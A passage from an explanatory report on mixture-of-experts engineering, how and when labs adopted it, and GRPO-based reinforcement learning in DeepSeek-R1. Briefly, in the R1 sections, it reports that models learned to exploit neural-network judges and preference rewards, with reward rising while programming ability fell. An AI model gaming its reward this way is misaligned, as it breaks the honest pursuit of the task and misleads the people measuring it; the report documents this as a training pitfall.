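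DeepSeek tested the change on two models. On the larger one, with 229 billion parameters, the bias method did better than the penalty on eight of ten benchmarks, equally well on one and slightly worse on one. On a set of programming problems, the model scored 46.3 with the bias method and 40.2 with the penalty.

A further experiment in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* suggests that the gain comes mainly from letting experts specialise, rather than from the bias itself. The old penalty required balance within every passage of text, so even a passage made up entirely of computer code had to use all the experts about equally. When DeepSeek applied a penalty over whole batches instead, a small test model reached the same error as with the bias method (2.253, compared with 2.258 for the old penalty). A slightly larger model showed the same pattern. A lab could therefore probably have got most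 of the gain by changing the old formula. DeepSeek-V4 still uses the bias, along with a weak penalty against extreme imbalance within one passage.

### Unstable training and dropped tokens

A small change in a router's scores can send a token to a different expert, so rounding errors do more damage than in a dense model. Labs want to store numbers in 16 bits because it is faster than 32, but when Fedus and colleagues did this throughout a 32-expert model, training diverged, meaning that the error grew instead of shrinking. An earlier Google system had avoided the problem by using 32 bits everywhere. Fedus and colleagues instead used 32 bits only for the calculations inside the router, and converted the results back to 16 before sending anything to another chip. This matched the quality of full 32-bit training and kept the 16-bit speed of 1,390 examples per second, compared with 1,160 for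 32-bit. They also started training from smaller random weights.

These fixes weren't enough for every model. A model with 395 billion parameters was sometimes unstable, so the team did not train it for the planned million steps. Another, with 1.6 trillion parameters but much less computation per token, was stable. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3 because of a sudden jump in the error. It did most of its matrix multiplications in 8 bits but, much like the Google team, kept the router at higher precision.

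Dropped tokens came from a limitation of the hardware and software. Google's TPU chips needed to know the size of every calculation in advance, but nobody can know in advance how many tokens will choose a given expert. The solution was to give each expert a fixed number of places:

expert capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor

With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has 160 places. If the router sends 200 tokens to one expert, 40 of them skip it and go on to the next layer unchanged. A higher capacity factor drops fewer tokens but leaves more places empty, and empty places still use memory and computation. Google's models typically dropped less than 1% of tokens.

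DeepSeek-V3 dropped no tokens in training or in use, which the company attributes to good load balancing. But Nvidia says processing every token can cause delays. When the number of tokens per expert varies, the GPU may have to wait while the CPU finds out how large the next calculation is. Nvidia has been writing code to avoid these waits.

### Traffic between machines

No single GPU can hold all the experts of a large model, so labs spread the experts across GPUs. This is called expert parallelism, and *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) traces it to GShard, a Google system from 2020. Each GPU computes which experts should process its tokens, sends the tokens to the GPUs that hold them, and later receives the results. In each exchange, every GPU in the group may have to send data to every other.

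Mixture-of-experts can move a lot of data between GPUs. For each token, DeepSeek sends 7,168 numbers to each expert at one byte each and receives them back at two bytes each. If all nine experts were on other GPUs, that would make about 190 kilobytes per token in each layer, or 11 megabytes over 58 layers. Each pass through the network involves 116 exchanges, and training needs another 116 to calculate the gradients.

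Dense models also need communication between chips, but they do far more computation for each parameter they store, so communication is a smaller share of the total. DeepSeek-V3's technical report gives a ratio of computation to communication of roughly one to one, so without countermeasures the GPUs would spend about half their time waiting for data. Nvidia gives a figure of up to 60% for unoptimised exchanges in models of this kind. Nvidia sells networking equipment and benefits from attention to the problem, but *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), from a different developer, also finds that communication between devices dominates training time. The TeleChat3 team raised training speed by about 15% just by reorganising the exchanges to suit the layout of the machines.

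DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 GPUs, eight to a machine, with software it wrote from scratch. It spread each layer's 256 selectable experts over 64 GPUs in eight machines. GPUs in the same machine could exchange 160 GB per second, but the network between machines carried only 50 GB per second.

- **Fewer destinations.** They allowed the router to send each token to at most four machines. A token crossed the slow network once per machine and then moved over the faster internal links to the right GPUs. Here the network restricted which experts the model could choose.
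- **Overlap.** A scheduling method called DualPipe works on two batches at once, so that the GPUs compute for one while data for the other is in transit. DeepSeek reports that this hid nearly all of the communication time.
- **Dedicated parts of each chip.** An H800 has 132 processing units. DeepSeek reserved 20 of them for moving data and wrote low-level code to keep them from slowing the rest.
- **Smaller messages.** Tokens travelled to the experts in 8-bit form, which halved the outgoing traffic compared with 16 bits.

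Hiding the traffic ties up the 20 reserved units, which are 15% of the chip, and Nvidia found in its own tests that setting them aside reduced the efficiency of matrix multiplication by roughly 20%. DeepSeek asked chip makers to build separate hardware to handle the traffic. Some of its solutions were temporary. For example, DeepSeek-V4 has no limit on the number of machines per token, which meant redesigning how its experts are spread over GPUs.

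GPUs are most efficient when they multiply large matrices, but the experts are small, and dividing a batch among hundreds of them leaves each with few tokens. Nvidia puts the figure at about 128 tokens per expert for DeepSeek-V3, while keeping the chip fully busy would take thousands. Matrix multiplication took about 70% of the running time for the dense 405-billion-parameter Llama model but less than half for DeepSeek-V3, where much of the rest went on sorting tokens, moving data and starting many small calculations. Engineers also had to write new kernels, the small programs that run directly on a GPU, to combine the work of many experts into one operation.

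Existing training software also assumed that every part of a layer would be divided among GPUs in the same way. This suits dense models. In a mixture-of-experts model, however, the attention matrices are large enough to split across several GPUs, while each expert runs more efficiently whole on one. In one of Nvidia's examples with 256 GPUs, dividing attention and experts the same way means a layer's experts can be split into at most eight groups. Dividing attention one way and experts another allows 64 groups on the same GPUs.

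The cost of all this is hard to estimate. DeepSeek puts the full training of V3 at 2.788 million GPU hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. That figure covers chips but excludes earlier research and experiments and the salaries of the engineers who wrote the software, so it isn't an estimate of what a rival would have spent to develop the same system.

### Serving many users

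A company that sells access to a mixture-of-experts model also needs many simultaneous users to run it efficiently. A chatbot produces one token at a time for each user, so in a dense model, 32 simultaneous users give every part of the network 32 tokens to process. In DeepSeek-V3, each selectable expert receives on average one token in 32, so it takes 1,024 simultaneous users to give each expert an average of 32 tokens. With fewer users, the GPUs spend most of their time fetching parameters from memory and little time computing with them.

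DeepSeek solved this by running the model on far more GPUs than are needed to hold it. It separated reading a user's prompt from writing the reply, because the two make different demands on the chips. The smallest unit for reading had 32 GPUs, each with eight experts and a copy of one busy expert. The smallest unit for writing had 320 GPUs with one expert each, and 64 of them held the shared expert and extra copies of busy ones.

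The copies are needed because spreading the load evenly across experts during training doesn't guarantee that it will stay even in use. Requests may be mostly about programming one hour and mostly in Chinese the next, so the busiest experts change. DeepSeek measured the load and periodically changed which experts were copied, for example every ten minutes. vLLM has since added the same kind of load balancing.

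Within five months of DeepSeek's technical report, the SGLang Team, an outside group with 96 GPUs, had built a service comparable to DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports that its service handled 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens per second on each machine of eight H800s. SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 52,300 and 22,300 on each machine of eight H100s. The chips and the mix of requests were different, so the numbers don't show which system was better.

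Serving DeepSeek-V3 to many people quickly and cheaply takes hundreds of GPUs, but running it for a single user takes far less hardware. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with one consumer GPU, can run the full model at nearly 20 tokens per second, because only the active parameters are used in each step.

The network also limits how fast each user can get a reply. Zhao and colleagues calculate that two exchanges per layer over the 50 GB per second network would limit DeepSeek-V3 to about 67 tokens per second, even if everything else worked perfectly. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs through links of 900 GB per second, which would raise the limit to about 1,200 tokens per second by the same formula. The higher figure holds only if computation speeds up as much as the network, and the DeepSeek team stresses that nobody had tested it.

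In Nvidia's own tests, sending tokens to experts spread over 64 GPUs took 4.6 milliseconds on H100s and 0.7 on GB200s. Nvidia sells this hardware and used its own transfer software, but faster links plausibly do help mixture-of-experts a great deal, since DeepSeek, which buys such hardware, reached a similar conclusion. The tests covered only one step of the process, so they don't measure how much faster a complete service would be.

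Software still matters on new hardware. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, claim a hundredfold improvement in serving performance within 26 days of DeepSeek-V4's release. A gain that large probably means the software was barely tuned for the model on the first day, but it also suggests that a new mixture-of-experts design can still require weeks of new work on serving software.

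### What changed and what stayed

Mixture-of-experts did not fit neatly into the existing transformer stack. In 2021, Fedus and colleagues explained why few people used such models by pointing to the success of dense ones. Citing Hooker, they attributed that success partly to how well dense models fit the chips. On that reading, mixture-of-experts began as a partial misfit for the chips, and engineers removed much of the misfit by writing software.

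The first labs to rebuild for mixture-of-experts had to do the most work. A lab that starts now can use Nvidia's training library and open-source serving software, which include many of the solutions that DeepSeek had to develop. Nvidia's library can even convert a trained dense model into a mixture-of-experts model, so the lab can reuse its existing parameters. These tools should have shortened the delay for later adopters.

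To adopt mixture-of-experts, labs changed almost nothing about how the network learns. The bias adjustment is an exception because it uses a simple counting rule instead of gradient descent, but it sets only one number per expert. DeepSeek-V3 also had a new form of attention and was trained to predict an extra token ahead. Neither depends on having experts, so they are not in the table.

| Rebuilt | Kept |
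|---|---|
| Feed-forward layers: a router and many experts replace a single network | Attention: every token still goes through the same attention part |
| Balancing: a penalty or a bias rule, with constant measurement of each expert's load | Training objective: next-token prediction, sometimes with a small balancing penalty added |
| Parallel training code: experts on different machines, with communication hidden behind computation | Data: the same kinds of text that dense models learn from |
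| Kernels: new GPU programs for sorting and sending tokens and for running many small experts together | Gradient descent: it still sets practically all the parameters, including the router's |
| Serving: large groups of GPUs, copies of busy experts, and separate units for reading and writing | GPUs: the same chips, although fast links between them became more valuable |

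## How long mixture-of-experts took to spread

Most of these tools came late in the method's history. Researchers published the original idea in 1991 and a version that saves computation in 2017, but no lab appears to have used the method in a flagship model until OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It then spread quickly, and by the spring of 2024 at least five of the nine labs had released a mixture-of-experts model. Meta waited another year, and Mistral went back to dense models for a while.

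### Research models, 1991 to 2021

In 1991 Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton trained several small networks, called experts, along with another network that learned which expert should handle each example. They wanted to stop different parts of a task from interfering with one another. In January 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google used the idea to save computation instead, by running only a few experts for each token. Their largest model had 137 billion parameters, which was very large for the time. It was a recurrent network, because Google had not yet published the transformer.

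Google's researchers then moved the experts into transformers. GShard, a translation system from June 2020, had 600 billion parameters, and the largest Switch Transformer of January 2021 had 1.6 trillion. The most persuasive result was GLaM, a general language model from December 2021 with 1.2 trillion parameters that used 97 billion of them per token. On average it beat OpenAI's dense GPT-3 across 29 language tests, and Google reported that training it took about a third as much energy as training GPT-3.

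Other companies soon followed. Alibaba's researchers also trained a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters in 2021. Meta's researchers published a simpler way of assigning tokens to experts in March of that year, and in December they published a family of mixture-of-experts language models with up to 1.1 trillion parameters. Compared with dense models of many sizes, these models needed only about a quarter of the computation to reach the same performance in modest training runs, but the advantage shrank as the runs grew.

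By the end of 2021, three of the nine labs had built very large mixture-of-experts models, but none of them used the method in its next flagship. Four months after GLaM, Google announced PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters. Patel (2023), in *The AI Brick Wall* for his research firm SemiAnalysis, still called PaLM the most advanced dense model anyone had trained and publicly described.

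### The reports about GPT-4

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. The claim that it uses mixture-of-experts is based on two reports from mid-2023, both covered in The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). In June, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, said GPT-4 had eight experts of 220 billion parameters each. In July, SemiAnalysis reported 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, with two processing each token.

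The reports differ on the design but imply almost the same total, 1.76 and 1.78 trillion parameters. Both could be roughly right, or both could come from the same source. Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch who worked at Meta, replied to Hotz that he might have heard the same thing, and that people passed such information around without saying it openly. If so, some people at rival labs knew before the public did.

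GPT-4's reported training cost is also easier to explain if the model used mixture-of-experts. SemiAnalysis put the cost at around $63 million. Six months earlier, Patel had estimated that a dense model with one trillion parameters would cost about $300 million to train. By these estimates, GPT-4 had nearly twice as many parameters as the dense model but cost about a fifth as much. The comparison is rough because the two estimates assume different amounts of training data, and it isn't independent support because both come from the same firm.

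All this makes it likely that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model, but that has only been reported, not confirmed. SemiAnalysis thought OpenAI was keeping the design secret because others could replicate it.

### First use at each lab

The table lists each lab's first general-purpose mixture-of-experts release separately from its first mixture-of-experts flagship, because several labs tried the method on a small model first. The grade applies to the flagship. The table leaves out the 2021 research models, which the companies did not offer as products.

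| Lab | First general-purpose release | First flagship | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Reported |
| xAI | Grok-1, November 2023 | Grok-1, November 2023 | Confirmed |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | Confirmed |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeekMoE 16B, January 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | Confirmed |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Confirmed |
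| Alibaba | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, March 2024 | Qwen2.5-Max, January 2025 | Confirmed |
| Moonshot | Moonlight, February 2025 | Kimi K2, July 2025 | Confirmed |
| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | Llama 4, April 2025 | Confirmed |
| Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Some of these dates need qualification. Outsiders could use Grok-1 from November 2023, but they didn't learn that it was a mixture-of-experts model until xAI published the weights in March 2024. Google first offered Gemini 1.5 Pro as a limited preview and described it as roughly level with the larger Gemini 1.0 Ultra, so it arguably didn't become the flagship until a few months later.

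OpenAI's first confirmed mixture-of-experts models are the two gpt-oss models, whose weights it published in August 2025. Koparkar's Nvidia blog post, *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models*, lists the larger one among the leading open mixture-of-experts models. Neither was OpenAI's flagship, and they are weak evidence about whether GPT-4, released more than two years earlier, used mixture-of-experts.

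Anthropic does not appear to have said whether any Claude model uses mixture-of-experts. Parameter counts for Claude circulate online, but they have no source, so they don't qualify even as "reported".

### The lags under different starting points

The invention lag is 32 years if measured from the 1991 paper to GPT-4. Starting with Shazeer and colleagues is fairer, because they were the first to run only a few experts per token in a large language model, which is what labs now mean by mixture-of-experts. From that start, the lag is six years and two months to GPT-4, or six years and ten months to Grok-1 if only confirmed cases count.

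The copying and spread lags vary much more, because at least three events could count as the first public proof that the method works at scale. The table lists each lag in calendar months and the lab whose release ended it. The GPT-4 row includes OpenAI as an adopter, and the other two rows include only confirmed cases.

| Event that counts as the proof | Copying lag | Spread lag | Spread lag, flagships only |
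|---|---|---|---|
| GLaM paper, December 2021 | 23 months (xAI) | 27 months (Alibaba) | 37 months (Alibaba) |
| Reports about GPT-4, June 2023 | 5 months (xAI) | 8 months (Google DeepMind) | 11 months (DeepSeek) |
| Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | 1 month (DeepSeek) | 3 months (Alibaba) | 13 months (Alibaba) |

Mixtral is the least plausible starting point. A lab can't design, train and release a large model in a month or two, so DeepSeek and Google must have started theirs before Mixtral appeared, and xAI had already released its model. The short lags in that row show several labs reaching the same design at about the same time.

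GLaM was certainly a public proof, but the spread lag measured from it is misleading. Only five of the nine labs existed in December 2021, and Anthropic's architecture is unknown, so at most four could count as confirmed adopters. The copying lag is more informative. Even if GPT-4 counts as the first rival mixture-of-experts model, it was released 15 months after Google published the evidence.

If the reports are right, GPT-4 is the best candidate, since it was the leading product of its day and every rival had a reason to study it. We could also count from its release in March 2023, three months earlier, because insiders may have known the design before Hotz spoke. Depending on the start date, the copying lag is five to eight months and the spread lag is eight to eleven. These figures don't prove that anyone copied OpenAI, since some of the labs may have chosen the method for their own reasons.

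Knowing how to build a mixture-of-experts model wasn't enough to make a lab adopt the method. Google, Alibaba and Meta had all trained very large ones in 2021, but Google took more than two years to bring the method into a flagship, and Alibaba and Meta took more than three. Three of the first five confirmed adopters, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, were founded in 2023.

### Meta's detour through a dense Llama 3

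Of these three, only Meta has published a clear reason for waiting. In July 2024 it released the largest Llama 3 model, a dense transformer with 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the team chose a standard dense design over mixture-of-experts "to maximize training stability". The team generally tried to keep development simple, and avoided more complex reinforcement learning algorithms for similar reasons.

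The size of the project helps to explain the caution. Meta used almost 50 times as much computation to pretrain this model as it had for the largest Llama 2, and an unfamiliar architecture would have added another way for a very expensive run to fail.

The Llama 3 team also argued that its dense design was not limiting performance, because its models beat the open mixture-of-experts models of the time. On MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, the dense Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scored 83.6, compared with 76.9 for Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. But Meta had trained its models on about 15 trillion carefully filtered tokens, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. It does show that a company with enough data and chips could stay competitive without experts, though it needed much more computation per token.

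Nine months later Meta switched to mixture-of-experts with Llama 4. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025) describes how Llama 4 kept the standard transformer but replaced its single feed-forward networks with up to 128 experts. The larger of the two models that Meta released had 400 billion parameters in total, almost the same as the dense Llama 3, but used only 17 billion per token, about a twenty-fourth as many as Llama 3. Meta said that experts gave better quality for the same amount of training computation, as its own researchers had found in 2021.

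DeepSeek-V3 appeared in December 2024, between the two Llama releases, and may have influenced Meta's change of mind. But Llama 4 followed only about three months later, so Meta may well have settled on experts before DeepSeek-V3 came out.

Meta then stopped disclosing its designs for a time. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, the company did not reveal the architecture of Muse Spark 1.1, one of the models that succeeded Llama. On 15 October 2026 it published the weights of a related model, which has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion per token (*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention experts, but the published design has 256 in each expert layer and uses eight per token.

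### Mistral's return to dense models

Mistral adopted mixture-of-experts early and publicly released a model built with it. On 8 December 2023, the company posted a download link for Mixtral 8x7B without any explanation, according to the software developer Simon Willison's *Mixtral of experts*. Three days later, Mistral's own *Mixtral of experts* (2023) claimed that the model beat the dense Llama 2 70B on most benchmarks and ran six times as fast. The Decoder's *Mixtral* called it essentially a small GPT-4.

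Mixtral was Mistral's best model for only a few days. As Willison noted, the company's new paid service already offered a stronger one. Mistral released the larger Mixtral 8x22B in April 2024, but its flagship that July, Mistral Large 2, was a dense model with 123 billion parameters. Mistral said this size let the model run efficiently on a single machine. That would matter to customers who run models on their own hardware, because a mixture-of-experts model of similar quality would probably need more memory. Mistral doesn't seem to have explained the choice further.

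Mistral's next flagship mixture-of-experts model was Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025 with 675 billion total parameters, 41 billion of them active, according to Mistral (2025). Mistral called it the company's first mixture-of-experts model since the Mixtral series. If that is literally true, everything Mistral released in the intervening 20 months was dense, including Mistral Medium 3, whose architecture it didn't disclose. In Koparkar's post, Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, describes the company's mixture-of-experts work as "starting with Mixtral 8x7B two years ago" and doesn't mention the interruption.

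Since then Mistral has committed more fully to mixture-of-experts. In March 2026 it replaced a dense model of 24 billion parameters with Mistral Small 4, a mixture-of-experts model. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the preview of a new flagship on 6 October, and Mistral published the model's weights on 29 October. According to Mistral (2026), the model has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion per token.

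A spread lag can't reflect a reversal like this, because Mistral counts as an adopter from December 2023 onward. Under a strict definition of a flagship, Mixtral doesn't count either, and Mistral's first mixture-of-experts flagship is Large 3. The fifth confirmed flagship is then Llama 4, which lengthens the flagship-only lag to 16 months from Mixtral and 40 from GLaM.

### Open models in late 2026

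By late 2026 the large open models had all moved to experts. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, in *LLM Architecture Gallery*, catalogues the designs of notable language models. In late November the gallery had 93 entries dated 2026, and 71 of them, or 76%, used experts. The split by size is much sharper:

| Total parameters | Mixture-of-experts | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 33 billion | 14 | 22 |
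| More than 33 billion | 57 | 0 |

The gallery mostly covers models with published weights, so it can't show what closed flagships use. It is also one person's selection and includes several versions of the same model, so the exact percentage means little, but 57 to none is too lopsided for the selection to explain. Koparkar states that over 60% of the open models released in 2025 used mixture-of-experts, as did the ten most capable. Her figure comes from a company that sells hardware for such models, and her chart's description counts Hermes 4 405B as one, although its developer built it from Llama 3, a dense model. Her selection also differs from Raschka's, so the two percentages don't measure growth from one year to the next.

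Companies still release small dense models, including some companies that also release mixture-of-experts models. Google's Gemma 4 comes in a dense version with 31 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts version with 25 billion. In August 2026, Alibaba released the dense Qwen3.8-27B, and Meta released Muse Glimmer, a dense model of about 30 billion parameters that Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends for running locally. IBM's Granite 4.1, with 30 billion parameters, is also dense, as are many models under five billion for phones and laptops. The largest dense entry of the year is a coding model with 33 billion parameters.

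This division makes sense because experts need a lot of memory, and on a personal computer with one user, memory is usually scarcer than computation. Experts are also no longer the only change to the original transformer, since many of the newer designs in the gallery change the attention parts or run some layers more than once.

### Why the method waited

Secrecy can't account for most of the delay. Google published its main results from 2017 to 2021, and Meta released models and code, so anyone who wanted to try the method in 2021 could read how it worked. Secrecy may have slowed rivals after GPT-4, and it makes the dates harder to establish.

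Immature tools explain more of the delay. Shazeer's group, Google's later teams and DeepSeek all had to write much of their own software, and training could become unstable. By late 2023 the tools had improved enough for a small start-up, Mistral, to succeed. The Decoder reported that Mistral was thought to have trained Mixtral with MegaBlocks, an existing library for mixture-of-experts models. But Google had good tools by 2021 and still made PaLM dense, and Meta was still worried about stability in 2024, after Mixtral had shown that stable training was possible at a smaller size. The obstacle for these companies was the risk of relying on the method in their largest and most expensive training run.

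Labs also had reason to doubt how much mixture-of-experts would help. Meta had found that its advantage shrank with scale, which would have discouraged anyone planning a much larger model. Labs could also make easier gains without a new architecture. In 2022 DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that training smaller models on more data gave better results for the same computation, and Patel wrote in January 2023 that most developers were doing roughly this with dense models.

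When training was cheap, a large percentage saving was worth little money. Patel estimated that training a model of Chinchilla's size would cost at least $1.75 million, compared with about $300 million for a dense model with a trillion parameters. A method that halved the computation would save about $0.9 million on the smaller model and $150 million on the larger one. The smaller saving might be less than the salaries of the engineers needed to make the method work. The engineering would cost more for the larger model, but probably far less than 170 times as much.

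Serving costs also gave most labs little reason to adopt mixture-of-experts before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Experts save money only when many people use a model at once, and few labs had that many users. Even after that, the savings were hard to achieve. SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-4 cost three times as much to run as OpenAI's earlier 175-billion-parameter model, partly because it needed larger groups of chips and kept them less busy. Mistral's single-machine flagship suggests that a dense model could still be the better choice in 2024, at least for a company whose customers wanted to run the model themselves.

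The most convincing account combines these last points. The savings grew with the size of training runs and the number of users, and better software made them easier to achieve, until the method was worth using for almost every large model. This would explain why several labs adopted it within a few months of one another and why dense models remain common only at small sizes. It is still an inference, because apart from Meta the labs have said little about why they waited. If this account is right, most of the six-year lag occurred because the benefit was too small at first, and a method with a large benefit from the start might spread faster.

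## How reinforcement learning for reasoning works and what labs had to rebuild for it

Reinforcement learning for reasoning brought large gains from the start. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that one of its models' scores on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, with no change to the network's architecture. Most of the new engineering went into software that has a model write millions of long answers, checks them and trains the model on the results.

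### One training step

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several rollouts for the same problem. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker gives each rollout a reward, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.
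3. The software compares each reward with the rest of the group to get a score called the advantage.
4. Gradient descent makes every token in a rollout more probable if the advantage is positive, and less probable if it is negative.

The formula for the advantage of rollout i is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here rᵢ is the rollout's reward, and the standard deviation measures how far the rewards typically lie from their mean. Suppose the model produces eight rollouts and two are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one rollout had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly.

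If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model learns nothing about the problem, and the computation for eight rollouts is wasted. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) drops such groups from training. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve occasionally, which requires a fairly capable model to begin with.

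Larger groups help with hard problems. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight samples will contain no correct answer 92% of the time, while a group of 64 will contain none 53% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often use far more samples per problem with GRPO than with older methods, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing samples within the group.

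The most common older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate at each token how well the attempt is going. This network is usually about as large as the model, so it needs a lot of memory and computation. Estimating progress is also hard when later steps in a long chain of reasoning may reverse earlier ones. GRPO drops this network and gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it reinforces useless detours in a correct solution along with the useful steps. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a small model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with its usual settings but came close after careful tuning. GRPO is therefore attractive mainly because it is simpler and uses less memory and computation.

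Developers usually divide a large batch of rollouts among several updates. By the later updates, the model has changed since it wrote the text. GRPO corrects for this by computing a ratio for each token t:

wₜ = token's probability under the current model / its probability when the model wrote it

The algorithm multiplies the advantage by this ratio, but stops moving a token's probability further once the ratio leaves a set range. With a limit of 20%, if a token in a correct rollout had a probability of 0.30, the algorithm stops raising it once it reaches 0.36. This keeps a single batch from changing the model too much.

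### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) said R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning work on language models, so the paper is a reasonable guide to what other labs built.

To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3 problems in mathematics, programming and logic, without worked solutions. It used fixed rules to reward the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required places. DeepSeek didn't use another neural network as a judge here because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in large training runs.

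Each training step used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek had the model answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer.

The model's responses grew longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Accuracy and response length both jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

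DeepSeek says the model's habit of checking and revising its work emerged from reinforcement learning. But it acknowledges that the pretraining data contained a lot of mathematical and programming text, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened habits the model had already picked up from this text. Leaked test questions are a less likely explanation for the gain, since the model had already seen the same pretraining data when it scored 15.6% before reinforcement learning.

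R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages, alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. The table shows the score after each stage on AIME and on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model judges the quality of general responses.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
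|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, including writing | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with checked answers and predicted human preferences | 79.8 | 87.6 |

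R1 scored only 1.9 points higher than R1-Zero on AIME, and 4.3 points lower on a test of graduate-level science. R1's extra training stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led the model to exploit them. In one experiment, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests.

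#### The stated cost

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a peer-reviewed version of its R1 paper in *Nature*, with what CTV News called its first estimate of R1's training cost. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) lists 101,000 GPU hours for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for preparing the fine-tuning data. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total of 147,000 hours comes to $294,000. The two training runs used 512 H800 GPUs for less than 12 days altogether.

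The largest cost that the $294,000 leaves out is training DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek started from, which took about 19 times as many GPU hours as the work this figure covers. It also leaves out salaries and the earlier experiments, which DeepSeek ran on a model with 30 billion parameters and an older type of GPU.

Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* cites blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate that developing R1 cost a few million dollars once V3 existed, and possibly $10 million. This is an outsider's guess, but the total could plausibly be several times the published figure, because a team has to write the software and test many variations on small models before the main run. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, also thought that "producing R1 given V3 was probably very cheap".

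### Generating text inside the training loop

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the network can process all the tokens of a passage at once. In reinforcement learning, the model first has to write the text, called a rollout, one token at a time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), which measures the energy used to build one family of language models, finds that generating rollouts took most of the GPU time and energy in reinforcement learning.

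Labs already had software that generates text quickly, because they needed it to serve customers. Their training software was separate, and neither was designed to pass a constantly changing model back and forth. DeepSeek's system for R1 connects them in four parts:

- **Generation.** Copies of the model write the rollouts using the serving software vLLM. DeepSeek arranged the experts across machines much as it does for customers.
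- **Scoring by other models.** The system loads any network that predicts human preferences, along with an older copy of the model. A small penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from that copy.
- **Checking by rules.** Programs compare answers, run code and check the format. This can be slow, so it goes on while the first two parts are working.
- **Training.** The system computes the advantages and updates the parameters, using the same DualPipe schedule as in V3's pretraining.

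After each step that uses a model, the system moves that model out of GPU memory to make room for the next step. DeepSeek could reuse much of its earlier work on mixture-of-experts, which partly eased its move to reinforcement learning for reasoning.

#### Keeping the chips busy

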